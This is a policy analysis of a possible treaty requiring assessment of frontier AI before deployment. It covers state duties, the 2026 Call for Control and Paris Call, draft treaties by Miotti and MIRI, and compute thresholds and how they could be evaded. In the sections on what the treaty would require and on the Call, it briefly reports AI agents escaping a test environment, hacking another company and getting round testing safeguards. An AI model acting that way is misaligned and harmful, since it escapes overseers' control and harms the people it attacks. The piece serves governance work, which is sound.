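# A treaty requiring assessment of the most capable AI systems before deployment, and what it would oblige states to do

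## What would the treaty require, and what exists today?

A treaty on assessing advanced AI would commit states to keeping the most capable AI systems out of use until someone has examined them for dangerous capabilities. Each member state would require developers under its jurisdiction to submit their systems for examination. It would also report the results to an international body, and prosecute people who evaded the duty or hand them over to a state willing to prosecute them. No treaty in force imposes these duties. Scientists and campaigners have asked for similar ones, a few groups have published draft treaties, and in September 2026 the leaders of twenty countries asked for part of what such a treaty would require.

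Policymakers usually call the most capable AI systems frontier models. In November 2023, 28 governments and the European Union met in Britain and issued the Bletchley Declaration. They used "frontier" to mean any highly capable general-purpose model that can perform a wide variety of tasks, as Computer Weekly reported in *AI Summit*, and added that such models match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day. That standard rises as models improve, and the best model of 2023 would now fall well short of it. A treaty therefore needs a test that developers can apply to their own systems without arguing about where the frontier lies.

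One candidate is training compute, the amount of arithmetic computers perform to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). For large language models, engineers estimate it as six times the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of data takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A developer can calculate this before training starts, which is convenient for a regulator, but the figure is only an indirect measure of what the finished system can do.

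People run evaluations to find that out. Testers may set a model hacking exercises on a closed network, ask it questions a would-be weapons maker would need answered, or try to persuade it to ignore its safeguards. For a pre-deployment assessment, somebody also has to examine the developer's safeguards and judge whether the test results and safeguards together are good enough for the system to go into use. The treaty's drafters would decide whether "use" includes work inside the developer's own company. That choice matters because OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and hacked another company in July 2026, according to The Straits Times article *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*.

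### The chain of duties

Suppose a company in state A has nearly finished training a covered system, meaning one capable enough under the treaty's test to require assessment. State A has already passed a law requiring the company to notify a national authority and give evaluators access. The evaluators may be the authority's own staff, an independent laboratory or, in a stronger design, people sent by the international body. They report what the system can do and how well its safeguards hold. The authority then decides whether the company may deploy the system, and state A sends an account of the assessment to the international body.

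Suppose the company's chief executive skips all this, deploys the system and moves to state B. The treaty would already have required state A to make that conduct a crime. If state B has also joined the treaty, it would have to extradite the executive or submit the case to its own prosecutors. Treaties on aircraft hijacking and torture already use this rule.

Each step depends on the one before it. Prosecutors in state B can't bring a case without an offence, the offence can't be written without a definition of a covered system, and the international body can do little with reports from countries that all test for different things. Drafters can also make one step strong and leave another weak. For example, a government could quite easily accept an international body that only files the reports it receives but refuse one that can forbid a deployment.

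### How a treaty binds states, and companies through them

Treaties bind states, so the duties of companies such as OpenAI and Mistral would come from national statutes, not the treaty itself. An international body could not fine either company unless states had given it that power and made it effective in their own law. In the United Kingdom, a treaty does not change private rights until Parliament legislates. In the Netherlands, some treaty provisions apply directly, but prosecutors would still need a statute that defines the offence and its penalty.

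The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, adopted in 1969 and in force since 1980, sets out how a state becomes bound by a treaty. The process normally has three steps. First, a government's representative signs the text, which shows that the state intends to proceed toward ratification. The state later gives its formal consent to be bound by ratifying the treaty, usually after a vote in parliament. The treaty then enters into force when the conditions in its text are met, most often a fixed number of ratifications. A state is a party only if it has consented to be bound and the treaty is in force.

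A state that has signed but not ratified the treaty would have far fewer obligations. Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention, it must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. It would not have to create an authority, test anything or report to anyone. It might breach Article 18 if it invited developers to move to its territory and deploy untested systems before the treaty took effect, though lawyers would dispute even that. A signatory can also end its Article 18 obligation by making clear that it does not intend to become a party. The United States signed the statute of the International Criminal Court in 2000 and wrote to the UN in 2002 that it did not intend to become a party.

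Ratification alone may not be enough to bring the treaty into force either. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has been open for signature since 1996 but is still not in force, because it requires ratification by 44 named states and several of them have not ratified. An AI treaty's drafters would have to decide whether to require ratification by both the United States and China. If they did, either government could keep the treaty from taking effect. Otherwise, it could take effect without binding the countries where most of the leading developers work, since a treaty creates no duties for states that have not joined it.

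On paper, the parties are strictly bound. Article 26 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires them to perform a treaty in force in good faith. A government that set up an authority to approve every system without reviewing it would be in breach, even if its paperwork were complete. Under Article 27, a party may not use its domestic law to excuse a breach. The United States could not defend itself by saying that Congress had declined to pass the necessary act, and Germany could not withhold reports because its trade secrets law forbade disclosure. (Article 46 makes a narrow exception for a state whose consent to the treaty manifestly violated a fundamental domestic rule on who may conclude treaties.) Careful governments therefore pass the necessary legislation before they ratify.

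The United States signed but never ratified the Vienna Convention, and France never signed it. However, governments and courts treat most of these rules as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined the convention.

### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

On 21 September 2026, with the UN General Assembly meeting in New York, Finland's president Alexander Stubb and Norway's prime minister Jonas Gahr Støre launched a short appeal, which the President of the Republic of Finland published as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The leaders write that capable systems have recently got round testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems, and that AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control. They then make three requests:

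1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluation, and should give qualified evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and see to it that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
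3. UN member states should build on existing mechanisms and explore the creation of an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when systems cross capability thresholds.

Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civil nuclear material, according to Anews in *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The leaders' text proposes something weaker. They ask member states to explore an institution, and when a system crosses a threshold, it would only call a meeting. Press accounts have sometimes overstated the proposal. In *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, cash.ch described an institution that would set binding standards and carry out checks itself, but the English text has only "set standards" and "enable verification". The Straits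 Times pointed out that the leaders do not outright suggest slowing AI development.

The Call creates no UN agency or compulsory testing regime and gives no technical thresholds, as Hindustan Times noted in *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). It uses the word "mandatory" in a request to companies, which is odd because a company cannot put itself under a legal duty to be tested. A government has to impose that duty, and the leaders do not say which one. They also do not define a qualified evaluator or sufficient access, or say what should happen when a system fails. Of the duties in the treaty's chain, the Call covers assessment and part of reporting, but not prosecution or extradition. Its reports concern incidents that have already happened, whereas the treaty would have states report on systems before deployment.

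Press reports differ on who signed. The list that the Finnish president's office published at the launch has 22 names, from the European Commission and 20 countries: Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Finland's president and prime minister are both on the list. A Finnish-language release from the same office, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), also counts 22 leaders and 20 countries. The Independent Singapore, in *Singapore Prime Minister Lawrence Wong*, put the original number of countries at 21, perhaps by counting the European Union as one, and reported that nine more had signed shortly after the launch.

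France, the United States, China, the United Kingdom, India, Japan and South Korea were not on the launch list. Two days later, Le Monde Informatique cautioned in *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* that a missing signature does not necessarily mean opposition. The Independent Singapore's report does not name the nine countries that joined later, so it doesn't show whether France was among them, but it confirms that the United States and China were still missing at the end of October.

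Everyone who signed the Call for a country was a head of state, head of government or foreign minister. Under Article 7 of the Vienna Convention, people in those offices can conclude a treaty for their state without further authorisation. The Call still has no legal force, because its signatories called on others to act and promised nothing themselves, so a state could ignore it without breaking international law.

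AlgorithmWatch, a civil-rights organisation in Berlin, objected that the approach is too slow. According to cash.ch, its director, Matthias Spielkamp, argued that a worldwide agreement would take years while the companies carried on, and that the EU and the US government could act at once under European legislation and existing laws against computer attacks, with prison for executives and fines in the billions. He has a point about time. But the laws against computer attacks apply once somebody has broken in, whereas a duty to assess is meant to apply before deployment. Any domestic law also depends on the government with jurisdiction over the company being willing to use it, and the treaty would oblige that government to other states to act.

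### Declarations so far, and the UN timetable

The Call is one of several non-binding texts. At the Seoul summit that followed Bletchley, 27 nations agreed to work together on thresholds for severe AI risks and on guidelines for safety testing, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. In September 2025, more than 200 prominent figures, including ten Nobel laureates, asked governments to agree on international "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026, as MLex reported in *Global 'red lines' on AI essential, say industry leaders, politicians, laureates* (2025). On 13 October 2026, around 400 scientists from 34 countries went further, as Report relayed from Reuters in *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026). They asked for an international body to oversee containment standards for AI systems capable of cyberattacks and to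 keep a registry of serious incidents. They also wanted developers to keep frontier models cut off from outside networks at first. They consider voluntary commitments from industry insufficient. The White House accord that six American companies had signed the previous month was voluntary and had no formal means of enforcement.

The newest text is the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), produced at a meeting that French President Emmanuel Macron hosted on 9 November 2026. Its signatories cite the Call for Control among earlier efforts and commit themselves to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. Six countries and ten companies signed. The countries are France and five that had already signed the Call for Control (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway), and the companies include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral.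 BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that the companies agreed to permit some independent testing, give early warnings and shut systems down when things go wrong. It adds that nobody yet knows how the commitments will be enforced.

The French safety group CeSIA said that the Paris Call lacks a means of enforcement, and Stanciuc (2026) observed in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that it contains no shared limits on risk. The US Treasury Secretary took part in the discussions, but the US did not sign, and neither did China, Google or Meta. The US and China have separately agreed to talk to each other about AI.

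Two instruments come closer to law. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and test them against deliberate attack. As a regulation, it binds companies throughout the Union directly. According to Report, the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, told Reuters in October that the act is sufficient against rogue AI systems. The act covers foreign developers that sell into the European market, but it does not oblige governments outside the EU to test, report or extradite. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI is a treaty, but it asks states to require testing before first use only "where appropriate" and has no clause on extradition.

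UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the Call on the day it launched and took up its request for an institution, according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026). The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a UN expert body that gathers evidence and has no power to regulate, released its first thematic brief the same day. The leaders behind the Call met again online in October and discussed practical cooperation. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, suggested a pilot programme in which interested countries would share reports of AI failures and near misses, much as airlines do, according to The Independent Singapore. The programme would be useful and is among the easiest measures on the list to agree to.

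The General Assembly has scheduled an informal plenary on AI for 15 December 2026, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, the UN's forum for governments and other interested groups, is due to meet in 2027. Neither is a treaty negotiation. A negotiation would normally begin with a General Assembly resolution appointing a committee to draft the text, and the process is slow. The UN Convention against Cybercrime took five years to get from that resolution, in December 2019, to adoption in December 2024, and it still needed forty ratifications to enter into force.

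## What do the published treaty drafts say?

Researchers and campaigners have been proposing draft treaties on advanced AI since 2023. Most would restrict AI far more than the leaders behind the Call for Control suggested. They also differ on whether states should forbid a covered system, allow it once assessors have approved it, or allow it until assessors object.

### Ban, permit and conditional halt

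Under a ban, no test result can make a system lawful. Under a permit rule, the developer can't deploy the system until somebody approves it. Under a conditional halt, the developer may carry on unless the assessors find a reason to stop it. Most countries apply a permit rule to medicines, so a drug company can't sell a new one until a regulator has approved it. American car regulation works more like a conditional halt. A carmaker certifies its own cars and sells them, and the regulator can order a recall if it later finds a defect.

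A permit and a conditional halt differ mainly when assessors are slow or unsure of their findings. If a developer submits a system to a short-staffed institute and hears nothing for three months, a permit rule keeps the system in the laboratory and the developer loses three months of sales. Under a conditional halt, the public may spend those months using a system that nobody outside the company has examined. If test results are inconclusive, the system likewise stays in the laboratory under a permit rule but can be deployed under a conditional halt. Drafters can also set a deadline after which a system counts as approved if the assessor has not replied.

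### Miotti's compute cap

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes two compute thresholds. Above 10²⁴ FLOP, states would prohibit the development, deployment, transfer, possession and use of civilian and military AI systems. Between 10²¹ and 10²⁴ FLOP, anyone developing or using a system would have to show that they were following appropriate safeguards, such as information security requirements, probabilistic risk assessments, predictions of dangerous capabilities and third-party audits. States would also ban AI at or above human level, regardless of how much compute was used to train it.

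The rule for the lower band resembles an assessment duty, but each state would decide what the duty involved. Miotti offers the safeguards as examples and does not say which authority would check them or when. One state could demand a full audit before training while another accepted a form filed afterwards, and both could plausibly claim to comply.

The upper ban is unusually broad because it covers possession. If a company had trained a system above the threshold before the treaty existed, or before coming within the treaty's territory, it would have to stop using the system and, on a literal reading, delete it.

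The parties would promise to negotiate in good faith to create an international agency, which would not yet exist when the treaty took effect. Once created, the agency would take over adjusting both thresholds. The agency could lift the moratorium if it had compelling evidence that it could safely build and deploy human-level AI and superintelligence. Until the agency existed, the parties would review the upper threshold in Geneva at least once a year and report suspected dangerous projects to the UN Security Council. Each state would also test an emergency plan for stopping a training run or cutting off public access to a model.

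### MIRI's two drafts

In 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research group, published two versions of a treaty meant to stop the development of superintelligence. The first, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appeared on If Anyone Builds It, the website for a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone.

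Article IV of this web draft sorts training runs by size:

- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, states would ban training altogether. They would also ban further training of an existing model above 10²³ FLOP.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the state would have to notify a new International Superintelligence Agency (ISIA) before the run started.
- Below 10²² FLOP, developers could train without telling the agency.

A notice to ISIA would include all the training code and an estimate of the compute. The state would also have to give ISIA staff supervised access to the training data, and ISIA could refuse the run if that access was insufficient. Developers could make small changes during training only if ISIA approved them in advance. The agency could ask for copies of the partly trained model and order a pause if it found worrying capabilities or behaviour.

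If ISIA does not respond within 30 days, the run may begin. But the agency can extend the period as often as it likes by giving notice that it needs more time, so in practice it holds something close to a permit power. A state that thinks the delay is excessive can appeal to the agency's director or its council.

Article XIII lets ISIA test finished models that developers trained within the limits. ISIA officials would run the tests at the agency's facilities or in data centres it monitored. The results would inform decisions on whether to revise the treaty's thresholds and its restrictions on research, but no article makes a model's release depend on the results. Although ISIA would closely review the plan for a system, a developer that had completed an approved run of 5 × 10²³ FLOP could put the model on sale before ISIA had tested it.

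ISIA's council would consist of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states. It would take most decisions by majority, so eight of the 15 members could change a compute threshold over the objections of both the United States and China. The agency's director could change a threshold alone in an urgent case, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. Exceptions for activities such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles would need approval from two-thirds of the council.

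MIRI's second version, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), gives the United States and China a veto each. It keeps the same compute bands but reduces the council to those two countries, though other powerful states could be added later. The council would act only when its members agreed, and either country could block a decision by the technical body that replaces ISIA. Scher and colleagues argue that this arrangement reflects where AI development takes place and that a small council can change the rules faster.

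They also dropped the 30-day rule. Before any training run above 10²² FLOP, an American and a Chinese inspector would both have to be present at the facility and approve the run in writing. Either could refuse or demand changes, and the training code could use only techniques on an approved list. The run could not begin if one inspector failed to respond, so this is a full permit system.

Countries other than the United States and China would have very little say. If the French company Mistral wanted to train a model at 10²³ FLOP in France, it would need signatures from an American and a Chinese official, and France would have no vote on the council. The two council members could also amend the agreement by themselves, whereas the If Anyone Builds It draft lets a single party block an amendment. The parliaments of France or India seem unlikely to ratify a treaty that two other governments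 could rewrite.

The United States and China are also a long way from inspecting each other's training runs. In September 2026 they agreed to hold a dialogue on superintelligence and open a channel for reporting incidents. According to War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026), neither measure includes any means of enforcement or verification.

### What a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would prohibit

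Miotti and MIRI both set their ban at 10²⁴ FLOP. A treaty with that limit would ban the leading systems instead of requiring their assessment. The example model in the previous section, at 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, would be at six times the limit. Scher and colleagues give figures of about 3 × 10²⁴ for DeepSeek-V3 and 5 × 10²⁴ for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, neither of which was the most capable model of its time.

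The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train Grok 4, which it released in July 2025. Dividing by the cap gives

5 × 10²⁶ ÷ 10²⁴ = 500.

Grok 4 took about 500 times as much compute as the drafts would permit. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would need two years to reach the drafts' limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. At the same speed, they would need about a thousand years to train Grok 4. Developers publish few figures for newer models, but the leading systems of late 2026 are very unlikely to fall under a limit that DeepSeek exceeded in 2024.

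MIRI chose the low figure deliberately. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit systems by what they can do, but they point out that nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. They argue that if testing begins only after a dangerous system exists, governments have to control everyone who might run it as well as everyone who might train another. They therefore want to stop development before that point. People could keep using existing models, including the 50 to 100 that had already passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, but developers could not train new ones of that size.

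A compute cap also weakens as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. If that rate continued, within six years a developer could train a model as capable as Grok 4 without exceeding the cap. Both MIRI drafts therefore also restrict research into better training methods.

The case for the ban is consistent if a sufficiently capable system might escape control before testing is finished. A government that expects tests to catch most dangers would, under the ban, give up the benefits of every future frontier model without examining any of them. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their plan forgoes beneficial uses of AI and that there is no political will for it.

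A newer proposal would enforce a ban through computer chips. In Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, members of an interdisciplinary research group recommend a "hardwired pause". Manufacturers would switch from making chips that can train frontier models to making chips that can only run approved models, and governments would phase out the older chips. The researchers think such a pause could last a decade or more. Somebody would still have to approve the models, but with training stopped, they would mostly be choosing among models that already exist.

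### Drafts with an international laboratory

Some drafters would let a single international laboratory develop models that companies may not. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) describes three such proposals. Under the Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation, which Tolga Bilge proposed in 2023, only a Joint AI Safety Laboratory could develop models above 10²³ FLOP, and nobody could develop them above 2.5 × 10²⁵. Training Grok 4 took about 20 times that upper limit, so even the joint laboratory could not have developed it. In a 2023 policy paper, Miotti and Akash Wasil proposed that a Multinational AGI Consortium (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence) develop models above 10²⁴ FLOP, whereas Miotti's treaty draft bans everyone from developing models above that level.

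The framework convention published by the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, sets its limits by level of risk instead of compute. Duncan Cass-Beggs and his co-authors would reserve models above a "tolerable" level of risk for an international laboratory and prohibit models above an "unacceptable" level until adequate means of controlling them became available. Evaluation results would help decide whether a developer could go further.

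States join a framework convention by accepting general obligations, then negotiate the details in separate agreements called protocols. The UN's climate convention works this way. Cass-Beggs and his co-authors list nine possible protocols for AI. A government could therefore ratify the convention before anyone had settled which systems it covered or who would assess them. That would make the convention easier to join, but the parties could spend years bound only by its general obligations.

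Even if only an international laboratory were allowed to develop these systems, somebody outside it would still have to judge whether they were safe, because the laboratory's staff would have their own reasons to want them in use. Robert Trager and his co-authors avoid this problem with a more ordinary permit, according to Scholefield and colleagues. They would require companies to hold a licence to train models above a compute threshold, for which they suggest 10²⁴ FLOP, and cloud providers could refuse service to companies without one. An international organisation would certify that each state met the agreed standards, but it would not certify individual models.

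### The Conditional AI Safety Treaty

After their review, Scholefield and colleagues propose their own Conditional AI Safety Treaty. It is a set of recommended provisions that has not yet been drafted as treaty articles. It still comes closest to the treaty described in the previous section, because developers could keep building leading systems unless assessors found the risk unacceptable. It does not cover prosecution or extradition.

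AI safety institutes, government bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute that test models and study their risks, would carry out most of the treaty's tasks. They would set the compute threshold, revise it over time and decide how developers should calculate compute. They could also add measures other than compute. Scholefield and colleagues don't commit to a number for the threshold. The treaty would ideally apply to public and private developers and to civilian and military models. It would not exempt an international laboratory.

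Developers above the threshold would face three kinds of audit. The first, an audit of the model, would combine evaluations with red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. Public assessors would see at least part of the model's inner workings. With the fullest access, they could inspect its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and retrain it to see what it could do. They would test the model during development, at intervals the institutes approved, as well as at the end.

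An institute could also ask the developer for a safety case showing that risks stayed below a set level. Scholefield and colleagues take the idea from industries such as nuclear power, where the US regulator's goal for new reactors is a less than 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage per year. Governments have not agreed on a comparable figure for AI.

The second audit covers information security. Someone who stole a model's weights could remove its safety filters, so the stolen model could be dangerous even if the public version is harmless. The third covers governance, including the company's procedures for managing risk and responding to emergencies. Auditors would also assess its safety culture, meaning whether managers and staff put safety first. The International Atomic Energy Agency already assesses safety culture at nuclear sites through visits, document reviews and staff interviews.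 Accredited private firms could carry out both audits, because other industries have established methods for them and the audits probably require less access to sensitive information.

Using three audits makes sense because model tests are unreliable on their own. Scholefield and colleagues quote the British institute's warning that evaluations can't yet certify a system as safe. But they attach a consequence only to the model audit. If an institute finds that a model poses an unacceptable risk, the states must make sure its development pauses. Scholefield and colleagues don't explain what should happen if a model passes its tests but the company then fails its security audit, which could be the more urgent problem.

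The wording is also unclear about how sure an institute must be. In one sentence, institutes "should be convinced" that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk. The next requires a pause if they determine that it does. Suppose a model excels at answering difficult questions about viruses, but nobody knows whether it would help a beginner make a weapon. The institute isn't convinced that the model is safe, but it also hasn't determined that the model is dangerous. The developer would have to wait under the first sentence but could continue under the second.

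Scholefield and colleagues describe the same disagreement among researchers. Luca Righetti assumes that policymakers will have to prove a model dangerous, so he wants tests whose results would persuade them to act, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make a biological weapon with a model's help. Miotti and Wasil want developers to provide affirmative evidence of safety, though they accept that developers can't yet fully explain how their systems reach conclusions. Righetti's approach suits a conditional halt, while Miotti and Wasil's suits a permit. Scholefield and colleagues describe the institutes' power as authority to pause development if the risks are unacceptable, so their treaty reads more naturally as a conditional halt.

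The institutes have no deadline to answer, developers are not explicitly required to wait for them, and no rule covers what happens if they never answer. It is also unclear which institute's answer counts. Security rules may prevent an institute from closely examining models developed abroad, so Scholefield and colleagues expect the institutes to accept one another's results. The American institute would then usually judge American models, even when its own government wanted an American company to win. China had no official institute when Scholefield and colleagues wrote in early 2025, although five Chinese organisations shared similar functions.

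The power to pause applies to development, and the provisions do not mention stopping deployment of a finished model. A lawyer could fix this fairly easily, for example by forbidding deployment until an institute had approved it in writing, with a deadline for the decision and a right of appeal. But that would replace the conditional halt with a permit requirement, and developers would object that a slow institute could keep a safe product off the market.

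### Proposals from late 2026

More recent authors focus on arrangements that the United States and China might accept. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both countries. (This is Craig Martin, not the Samuel Martin who worked on the conditional treaty.) In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026), they argue that constraints on both development and deployment can be verified, reported and independently audited. Covering deployment matters because MIRI's drafts would have inspectors study a training run in detail but leave the release of the finished model to its developer.

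*The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) proposes a pact with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes, which is close to a conditional halt. The two countries would agree in advance on what should cause concern, so they could have less room to argue about it once a particular model was at stake.

Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr propose starting without either power. According to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), they suggest that countries such as India, Japan, Brazil and the EU's members make access to their combined markets depend on mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent audits. Companies would in effect need a permit to sell there, and the American government would not need to ratify anything. The requirement would not stop them from using untested systems internally or selling them elsewhere.

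### How the main drafts compare

The table sets out the rules in Miotti's draft, MIRI's two versions and the Conditional AI Safety Treaty.

| Draft | Trigger | Assessor | Decision power | If the assessor is silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti, 2023 | Safeguards from 10²¹ FLOP; ban above 10²⁴ | Not named; third-party auditors are one example | Each state regulates the lower band; no approval is possible above the cap | No rule in the lower band; the ban still applies above the cap |
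| If Anyone Builds It, 2025 | Notice from 10²² FLOP; ban above 10²⁴ | ISIA | ISIA can refuse or pause a training run, but has no decision on release | Training may start after 30 days, unless ISIA extends the period |
| Scher and colleagues, 2025 | Approval above 10²² FLOP; ban above 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors, with a technical body | Either inspector can refuse a training run | Training may not start |
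| Scholefield and colleagues, 2025 | A compute threshold that safety institutes would set | Safety institutes for models; accredited private firms for security and governance | Institutes judge the risk, and states enforce a pause in development | No rule; development probably continues |

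## Which AI systems would be covered, and from what moment?

All four main drafts use training compute to define which systems they cover. A treaty could instead use what a system can do or how much its developer spends. Drafters would also have to choose when the duty to assess begins, which could be at any point from planning a training run to releasing the model.

### Training compute

A developer can estimate training compute from its own plans. If a company intends to train a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, the usual formula gives

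6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

This model would exceed the EU AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, above which the law presumes a systemic risk. It would have fallen below the 10²⁶ threshold for reporting in President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements. Only four give a number, and their thresholds for a ban range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. No experiment has shown that danger begins at any of these figures, and the drafters at If Anyone Builds It describe their own as best guesses.

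Outsiders mostly depend on the company to tell them how much compute it used. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) warns that companies may not disclose the exact amount, or even track it. A treaty would therefore have to require companies to keep records and to count compute in the same way. Under *Article II*, from If Anyone Builds It, developers count either the operations they ran or the 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. Without that rule, a company that trained in 8-bit arithmetic might claim that each operation counted as only half an operation.

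Compute is a weak indicator of danger, but *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) treats any useful threshold as a compromise between what deserves scrutiny and what people can measure. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) defends compute and cost thresholds for light duties such as registration, where wrongly including a harmless model does little damage. A rule that keeps a model off the market needs better evidence. Few developers would be affected in any case, because only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025).

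### How a fixed threshold ages

The threefold yearly gain in efficiency that Scher and colleagues cite would quickly undermine a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. After three years, a developer could match a model that takes 10²⁵ today with

10²⁵ ÷ 3³ ≈ 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP.

If efficiency improves sixfold a year, the figure is 10²⁵ ÷ 6³, or about 4.6 × 10²².

Nobody knows very precisely how fast the compute needed for a given performance is falling. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two to six times a year, from a 2024 study. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports two estimates. The first, from 2024 and based on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, is that the compute needed halved every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months). The second, based on the falling price of running open models and adjusted for cheaper hardware, is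 3.2 times a year (90% interval 1.5 to 6.8). *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares older models with newer ones that match them using less compute, and finds a median gain of about ten times a year. But individual results range from 2 to 400 times, and the paper calls the method quite unreliable.

The table converts the halving times into yearly gains and applies them to a model that originally took 10²⁵ FLOP.

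| Estimate | Yearly efficiency gain | Compute needed after three years |
|---|---|---|
| 231 language models, slow end of the interval | 1.8 times | about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 231 language models, central estimate | 2.7 times | about 5 × 10²³ FLOP |
| 231 language models, fast end of the interval | 6.3 times | about 4 × 10²² FLOP |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, median | 10 times | about 10²² FLOP |

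The highest and lowest answers differ by a factor of almost 200. Progress may also be less steady than a yearly average suggests. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72% of the gains it measures, on a logarithmic scale, to the move from older networks called LSTMs to the transformer, the design most language models now use. At very small scales, the same decade of research brought much less improvement. Another design change that large could make a threshold obsolete soon after the parties had revised it.

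Meanwhile, the compute that developers use for their largest models is growing about fivefold each year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. In February 2025, *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* noted that no known model had crossed 10²⁶ FLOP. A year later, the safety report judged that the largest runs had probably passed it. The parties therefore have to decide whether to keep raising the threshold so that it covers only the few leading models, or keep lowering it so that it covers every model above a certain level of danger. Each reduction would bring more developers under the treaty.

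### What the training total leaves out

The formula above covers pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then usually apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. Generating these attempts also takes computation, roughly two operations per parameter for each token the model writes. If the 400-billion-parameter model wrote a trillion tokens of attempts, that would take 8 × 10²³ FLOP, not counting the computation needed to update its parameters. *Article II* includes reinforcement learning in its definition of a training run, but the draft has no rule for adding up successive runs on one model, so a developer might divide a large run into ten smaller ones, each under the limit.

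Computation used after training is harder to deal with. A developer can have a finished model reason at length, or try a problem many times and keep the best answer. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, suggests that a capability needing 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10²⁴ in a model that uses extra computation in these ways. Neither the EU's threshold nor the revoked American one counts computation used after training. According to *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), many thresholds would have missed the first reasoning models, which were plainly at the frontier.

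Avoiding a threshold this way makes each answer more expensive. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites a rough exchange rate in which ten times the computation per answer makes up for ten to a hundred times less training. At that rate, cutting training by a factor of 100 would make each answer 10 to 100 times as expensive. That would be ruinous for a company serving millions of customers, but somebody who wants a single way into a bank's network might accept it, which is a problem for a treaty concerned with cyberattacks.

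Developers could also avoid a compute threshold through distillation, which means training a small model on the answers of a large one. The small model acquires much of the large model's ability for a fraction of the compute. Drafters could add the large model's compute to the small model's total, but a developer who distilled a competitor's model would not know that figure. Fine-tuning, which means further training for a particular purpose, takes even less compute, typically under 1% of the amount used to train the original model, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

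When a developer publishes a model's weights, anybody with suitable computers can fine-tune it and the developer can't recall it, so only an assessment before publication could keep the model out of circulation. That assessment should also cover how others could modify the model, including by removing its safeguards. The treaty would then have to specify who is responsible for modified versions. If the compute used to train the original counts towards every modified version, a student who fine-tunes a covered model for a week would need an international assessment. If it doesn't count, a company could turn the same model into a hacking tool without one. A separate threshold for added compute would exempt the student, but it might exempt the company too.

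### What the system can do

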